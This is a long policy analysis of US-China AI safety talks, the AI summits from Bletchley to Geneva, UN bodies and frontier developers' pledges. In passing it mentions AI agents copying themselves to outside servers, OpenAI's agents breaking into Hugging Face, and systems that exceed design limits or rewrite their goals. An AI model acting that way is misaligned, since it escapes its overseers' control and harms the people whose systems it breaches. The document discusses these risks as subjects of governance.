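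The same month, China's minister of state security said AI directly threatened the country's political and ideological security because hostile forces could use it to invent political rumours. Chinese rules already require public chatbots to uphold socialist values. A joint guideline on "safe" AI could therefore cover political censorship in China, even if a US company understood it differently. A guideline about a specific failure, such as an agent that copies itself to an outside server, would avoid most of this problem.

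Safety has usually come second to growth in Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. International meetings such as the 2023 Bletchley summit helped make their concerns respectable in China. This is some evidence that contact between experts can influence official policy over several years.

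### Contacts between US companies and Chinese experts

Before the current official talks, OpenAI and other US developers met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Such meetings are often called Track II, or unofficial, dialogues because the participants do not formally represent their governments.

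In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international efforts to slow the development of more powerful systems.

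Ng said the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did too, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. But Concordia does not represent the Chinese government, so it can only report what it knows about official thinking. A US developer that relied on one organisation for this information could easily mistake the views of Chinese safety researchers for those of the officials who would sign an agreement.

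Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it has similar contacts. A company could easily publish the date, participants and topics of each meeting, which would help it answer critics at home who suspect it of passing technology to China.

### What US developers have proposed

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed a US-led body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with China as a member. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, and an AI version could check how companies use large amounts of compute. Beijing would notice, however, that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty the IAEA's checks bind states without nuclear weapons far more tightly than the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency led by the United States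 could be similarly lenient towards the country that is ahead. China's preference for United Nations bodies is another obstacle.

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked only for an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Countries could do much of that work before agreeing on any limit, and it resembles the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation between rivals.

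Anthropic's chief executive proposed a sequence in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
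2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law may forbid it.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

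Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a lead of only four to seven months, US companies could not delay that long and stay ahead unless Chinese companies slowed down too, either because China agreed to it or because they lacked compute. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls will extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, which would allow that delay without China's cooperation.

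Amodei became more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones, and to let the government halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. If the wait delayed each generation of models by the full 60 days, two generations would use up a four-month lead over China. The lead may shrink by less than that, since companies can do other work while they wait and Chinese companies partly follow US advances.

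OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Such a limit would have to apply in China too, or it would bind only the developers that accepted it.

### How China answered

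At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the calls for a slowdown. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the *South China Morning Post*'s account. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. But Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions are narrower than Amodei's plan but cover part of the same danger.

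Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and asked the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it.

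These views are useful evidence because the speakers are close to policy and were addressing the slowdown proposals directly, although they are conference experts, not negotiators. A US developer can reasonably conclude that China is more likely to accept common definitions of incidents than a common limit on the pace of AI development.

### The official US-China dialogue

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first of a new series, since they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

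| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington; both governments announce a continuing dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sets out what the United States expects from the dialogue |
| 16 November | The US government issues its rule on remote access to chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet for about an hour in Shenzhen |
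| 20 November | Bessent says they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions |
| Early December | The *South China Morning Post* reports that the status of the dialogue and channel is unclear |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

In brief announcements in September, the US and Chinese governments each said the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the State Council referred to AI.

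Neither passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager whom AFP interviewed, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer the call at each end. Without such details, companies can't know when to alert their governments, and governments can't know when to alert each other.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, but written testing procedures would be much safer to share than the tests themselves. A developer could help by giving US officials a version of its procedures that is suitable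 to share with China.

It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, which loosely counts as an exchange of views, but they had about an hour, and trade, Taiwan and Iran also came up. The *South China Morning Post* noted that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the summit. Officials may have met in private, but nobody has publicly reported a separate session on testing methods or a working incident channel.

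Bessent presented the agreement on military decisions as a major achievement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying in a television interview that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". By his account, the agreement goes beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge. The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

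Even as Bessent interprets it, the agreement places no requirements on companies that train models. It may also leave out most hacking, since a single cyber operation may not count as a major military action. The US National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos in cyber operations could probably continue unchanged.

Before the September summit, experts quoted in Fortune did not expect Trump and Xi to agree to slow AI, and they were right (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that a grand bargain or AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about the US and China working together and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the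 US working with China*).

An incident channel could fail even if both governments set it up. On the Trivium podcast, Schaefer cited China's handling of COVID-19 as a sign that Beijing might not share information about a serious AI incident. The American record is not much better, as OpenAI's late notice to Australia showed. A rule requiring notice within a fixed time, even when the facts are incomplete, would help with delays on both sides. It wouldn't help against a government determined to hide an incident, so each side would still need its own ways of detecting one.

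### Whether a large lead makes talks easier

Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if democracies are well ahead in AI. Critics think pressing for a lead convinces Beijing that the talks are a way to hold China back.

Anthropic's view depends partly on how a country behaves when it is behind. A government that expects to lose a race has good reason to agree to stop it, and even Kokotajlo, who is wary of chip controls, thinks this could sway Beijing. But a government that is behind may instead try harder to catch up. Beijing's refusal of H200 chips in favour of domestic ones suggests that it is doing so for now.

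The lead has had a clearer effect on Washington. Chan said Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more leeway to approve AI discussions. It hasn't made him willing to give anything up. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

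In the early 1960s, while it was ahead, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It gained from doing so because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. In 1988, when neither country was clearly dominant, they worked together on verifying nuclear tests. The first case supports sharing safety tools with a weaker rival, but neither case shows that a weaker rival will accept limits because it is weaker.

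A large lead would also have to exist before anyone could negotiate from it. A September report from Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and open-weight competitors at just over four months, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. If governments postponed talks until the lead reached 12 to 24 months, they could also delay the verification work that Marsh wants to start early.

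A lead may also be too large. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage he believes Amodei wants, and why a small advantage in AI models should decide a contest that also depends on factories, energy and alliances. He accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. On China's reaction, *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a rival facing a decisive disadvantage may turn to sabotage. The best lead for negotiation would therefore be large enough that China takes an offer seriously but not so large that it attacks out of fear, though nobody has shown how many months that is.

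Critics of the lead-first approach can cite Chinese state newspapers, which questioned Amodei's motives in response to his September essay. *China Daily* called the essay a "self-serving bid for profit". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* describing it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Schaefer, who doesn't write for the Chinese government, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

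This shows that Beijing links a slowdown to containment, but it doesn't show that chip controls are why Beijing refuses to slow down. Gao's argument that development comes first would still apply if the United States lifted every control. State newspapers also have reason to question an American company's motives no matter what the company proposes.

Events in November offer limited evidence that US pressure on China over AI does not end all safety talks. The US government issued the rule on remote chip access three days before Trump met Xi, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. At about the same time, the United States and nine allies signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to secure their AI supply chains against China. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks that same week, and Chinese experts were still asking for a working incident channel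 in December.

The lack of a follow-up meeting between Bessent and He fits the critics' view better. It could have been a response to the rule, but the spying allegations around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, or a crowded schedule could equally explain it.

So far, competition has not prevented the least demanding forms of cooperation, and there is little reason to delay them until the US lead grows. A larger lead might, however, make China more willing to agree to limits on AI development, but only if the United States also offered to limit itself, and it would find that less attractive while ahead. Critics are therefore right that a lead alone will not produce an agreement, and Anthropic is right that Chinese companies would gain if US companies slowed down without one.

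### Backing chip controls and an agreement at once

In his November essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and supported three bills that would tighten controls on chips and other advanced technology. OpenAI reportedly backs tighter limits too. The two positions are consistent, since a company that slows down may want protection from being overtaken, but Beijing may still see two policies that each benefit the same company.

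Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many AI safety views are "very genuinely held" but that commercial interests also matter. Cheap Chinese models threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales, and Anthropic completed the largest stock-market flotation in history two weeks before Amodei's essay. A Chinese official could believe Amodei is sincere and still suspect that Anthropic would object more loudly to a safety policy that helped its competitors.

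How believable the combination is depends partly on which controls the company chooses. Tracking chips and stopping smuggling would support an agreement, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. Limits on rented compute could also fit, if a Chinese company could regain access by letting inspectors check its use. Denying China the equipment to make its own chips is harder to reconcile with an agreement, because that would hold China back whether or not it complied.

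A developer could deal with this by saying when it would support relaxing a control. For example, it could offer to back the sale of inference-only equipment to China if Beijing declared its largest data centres and admitted inspectors. Beijing could reject the offer, but it could no longer say that the developer wanted restrictions regardless of China's behaviour. The US government would still decide, so the developer should promise only to lobby for the change.

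Slowing its own work would be even better evidence. Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. But it is hard to judge how much the delay would hurt Anthropic, since it can use the time for other work and its share price rose by more than 10% that day as it recovered from an earlier fall.

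The Chinese government will also look at what foreign inspection the developer itself accepts. If a US company wants Chinese data centres open to inspection, it should be prepared to let Chinese inspectors verify the compute in one of its own, using equipment that hides customers' data and model weights. The company would need the US government's permission, which it might not get. If it applied and published the answer, others could see whether the company or its government was the obstacle.

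## Taking part in summits and United Nations processes

Most countries take no part in the US-China dialogue and have no institute that can test a frontier model. They meet AI developers mainly at the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and, more recently, at the United Nations. A developer has to decide whom to send to these meetings, what to sign there, and whether to object publicly when a host leaves severe risks off the agenda.

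### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Summit | Developers present | What companies promised | What governments signed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | To work with governments on testing models before and after release | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | China did not join the testing plan |
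| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | xAI's Elon Musk and Samsung's chairman, by video | The Seoul commitments | Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign its statement |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind | Nothing new on severe risks | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, including China | The US and the UK |
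| New Delhi, February 2026 | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind | To share data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages | New Delhi Declaration: more than 80 countries, including the US and China | No leading AI power |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The summits' names changed with their subject, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit. The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the British summit, refers to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Before that summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Several did, which prepared the way for the promises made at the Seoul summit.

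In Paris the main subject was investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private spending on AI in France, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation and to international rules that would hold back US companies. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

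The developers also disagreed about what the Paris summit should have done. Before it began, Altman wrote in *Le Monde* that governments should let innovators innovate if they wanted growth and jobs. As it ended, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a public statement. He wanted the next one to spend more time on the speed of progress, security risks and economic disruption. His criticism was unusual for a guest, but it did Anthropic little harm, because the company had no promise of its own at stake and the French government had already got its publicity.

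The New Delhi summit did not take up most of Amodei's agenda. Indian companies announced very large investments in data centres, and the declaration dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. Amodei and Altman both attended anyway. India was the second-largest market for both Claude and ChatGPT, so neither company could easily have boycotted the summit. Altman said in his speech that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, an idea OpenAI developed in its May proposal.

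The Swiss president announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the next summit. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following year. The Swiss government has since confirmed the June dates and set two priorities, which NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) describes as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is therefore back on the agenda, though in a much broader sense than at Bletchley. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the European physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations with a budget of nearly 6 million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

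### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The host of a summit chooses the guests and the subject, whereas the United Nations has to include every member state. This makes UN meetings slower but gives a small country the same formal standing as the United States. In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can impose rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel, which has 40 expert members, assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss what to do about those risks and benefits.

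The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly decides by majority and approved them. One of the panel's co-chairs is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the panel called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

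The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that it drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable compute. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a training network.

Participants had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that most non-government groups ranked safety first, whereas governments gave priority to building their own capacity to use AI. A developer that wants these governments to support incident reporting or testing standards would therefore probably have to offer something they want as well, such as training for their cyber agencies or help in repairing vulnerable software.

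### What Altman and Amodei asked of the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. France's foreign minister chaired the meeting. Altman spoke in the chamber, and a photograph in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) shows the other two taking part by video.

The Council first discussed AI in 2023, when China's representative said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Anthropic's Jack Clark addressed that meeting. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records speakers calling AI a "double-edged sword" at a debate in September 2025. The 2026 meeting was different because the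 heads of two leading developers made specific requests.

According to ABC News, Altman asked for international standards for AI, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to tell each other about safety problems. He also said that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

Amodei asked for four things, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

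1. Agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Common standards for testing models.
3. Stronger systems for evaluation and verification.
4. International reporting of serious safety incidents.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei wanted the common tests to cover both the misuse of models and the loss of control over them.

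Both lists include standards and incident reporting, so a government can treat those as requests from both companies. Altman made his request for speed only 13 days after OpenAI notified Australia late about the Medicare breach. The late notice doesn't make his request wrong, but OpenAI could have begun to meet it without the Council's help.

Amodei's first request may be the most achievable. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Governments could extend the laws they passed under it to cover help from AI, without creating a new agency. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, met Chinese contacts in July, and they seemed more open to joint work against people who misuse AI in biology, chemistry or hacking than to proposals about losing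 control of AI.

Common testing standards would be much harder to get. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and said international cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. The United States can veto any Council resolution, so the two chief executives were asking for something their home government could block. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger rules and cross-border cooperation in an emergency, but China also has a veto. Kratsios's position still leaves room for a voluntary testing standard or a shared form for reporting incidents.

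Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down by itself before and promised that it would do so again. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the days since their first calls to pace frontier AI development. Releasing a model is compatible with these promises if the model is safe enough, but each company decides whether its own models are.

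Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, told governments not to accept the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race. He said the race results from choices the companies make and is "not a law of nature". Altman partly agreed, saying OpenAI did not think competition prevented it from slowing down. Altman's statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's written policy, which gives the danger of falling behind as a reason not to promise a pause.

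### Shanghai and China's new organisation

China holds its own annual meeting, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which combines a trade fair with political speeches. The ninth took place from 17 to 20 July 2026. Xi Jinping spoke there in person for the first time and referred to the risk of losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She doubts that he meant the term as AI safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

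The visitors the Asia Society sent to Shanghai came back with different impressions. Graylin's contacts told him that regulators still think of safety mainly as controlling information, and that companies give little priority to loss of control. Paul Triolo saw a growing network of Chinese institutions able to test frontier models and thought official attitudes were starting to change. Both could be right, because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. A developer that wants to discuss loss of control would therefore do better to start with the institutes.

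On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi as saying it answers the call of the Global South. The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia. No major Western democracy joined. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 34 a year per founding member if only founders received them.

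WAICO is not part of the UN system, but Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China has had little success founding such organisations before, and wants to see a broader membership before she is convinced by this one. Graylin agrees about the motive, but notes that WAICO's programme closely matches the UN's proposed fund. He recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in its technical work on evaluation, because a boycott would leave the subject to China.

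US companies have appeared at the Shanghai conference. The Japan Times (2025) mentions Musk as a featured guest in earlier years, though his company Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, which gave him a reason to attend that most AI developers lack. The DigiChina commentary by five specialists mentions no US frontier developer as a participant in 2026, but it is mainly about Xi's speech and Chinese policy, so this is only weak evidence that none attended. Only states have joined WAICO, and the US is not among them, so a US developer has no formal way to take part.

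A developer could still send researchers to the conference's public safety sessions. Graylin heard unprompted support there for an international standard for safety evaluation, perhaps linked to the UN. He also heard a proposal modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the US and Soviet navies common signals and rules so they could avoid collisions without trusting each other. The AI version would have a shared list of incident types, a common reporting form and agreed thresholds for urgency. This is close to what Altman and Amodei requested in New York. A company could publish a draft of all three without revealing anything about its models.

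### A test for whether attendance mattered

A chief executive's presence at a summit is little evidence of what the company did afterwards. A stricter test is whether the company made a promise with a date, a named outside body was responsible for checking it, and the company later changed its conduct.

| Summit and promise | Date | Named body to check | Later change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
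| Bletchley: let governments test models | None | Government institutes run the tests, but none reports on who refuses | Yes, after about a year, at some companies |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | By the Paris summit | None | Yes, at up to nine companies |
| Paris: support free online safety tools | None for the companies | None | Some, on a different kind of risk |
| New Delhi: share data on AI use | No firm test of completion | None | Too early to tell |

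Companies were slow to keep the Bletchley promise. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given the UK institute pre-release access to their models. The joint British and American tests of unreleased models came only later that year. The promise had no deadline, so the delay did not break it, and no company had to explain it.

The Seoul promise was the most successful because it set a deadline. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed. The summit therefore prompted at most nine of the other seventeen companies to publish one. Several of the nine published within days of the deadline, which suggests that it at least affected their timing.

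Companies made no promise on severe risks at the Paris summit to which the test could apply. The nearest equivalent is ROOST, a nonprofit launched there with support from OpenAI, Google and others to provide free tools for protecting people online, especially children. OpenAI later worked with it on openly available models that classify harmful content. This work is useful even though the promise behind it fails two parts of the test, but it has almost nothing to do with the dangers discussed at the Bletchley summit.

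Nearly any statistical report could count as keeping the New Delhi promise on usage data. Before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people use their products. To show that the promise changed anything, they would have to release data they had previously withheld, such as data on which jobs their largest customers have automated in India. The Geneva summit would be a good time to ask for it.

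### Are summits a substitute for binding rules?

Critics say that companies attend summits to look responsible while avoiding laws. The record partly supports them, since none of the company promises in the table carries a penalty. In August 2024, three months after promising at Seoul to publish a safety framework, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required one by law. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. The governor later vetoed the bill. A company can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but the veto left OpenAI with a promise it could revise and no federal law in the bill's place.

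Supporters reply that the summits led to the AI safety institutes and to the first promises that American, European and Chinese companies made jointly. This is true, except that the UK institute grew out of a task force that the British government had set up months before Bletchley. The summit gave it a public launch and foreign partners. The network of institutes owes more to the summits, because governments agreed at Seoul to work towards it.

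Later legislation also weakens the critics' argument that voluntary promises replaced law. The EU, California and New York have since made safety frameworks compulsory. The main obstacle to global rules since 2025 has been the US government, which rejects them even when the heads of US companies request them.

Supporters of the summits are right about Bletchley and Seoul, where companies accepted tests and a deadline that later became the basis for law. Critics have a better case against Paris and New Delhi, where the same chief executives attended but committed to much less. Hosts bear much of the responsibility because they set the agenda, but developers can make commitments without the host's permission. Before the Geneva summit, Anthropic or OpenAI could commit to publishing, by 21 June 2027, a list of every serious incident its models had caused abroad and how long each affected government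 had waited to be told. The company could also ask an outside body, such as the Swiss organisers or an AI safety institute, to check the list against its internal records.
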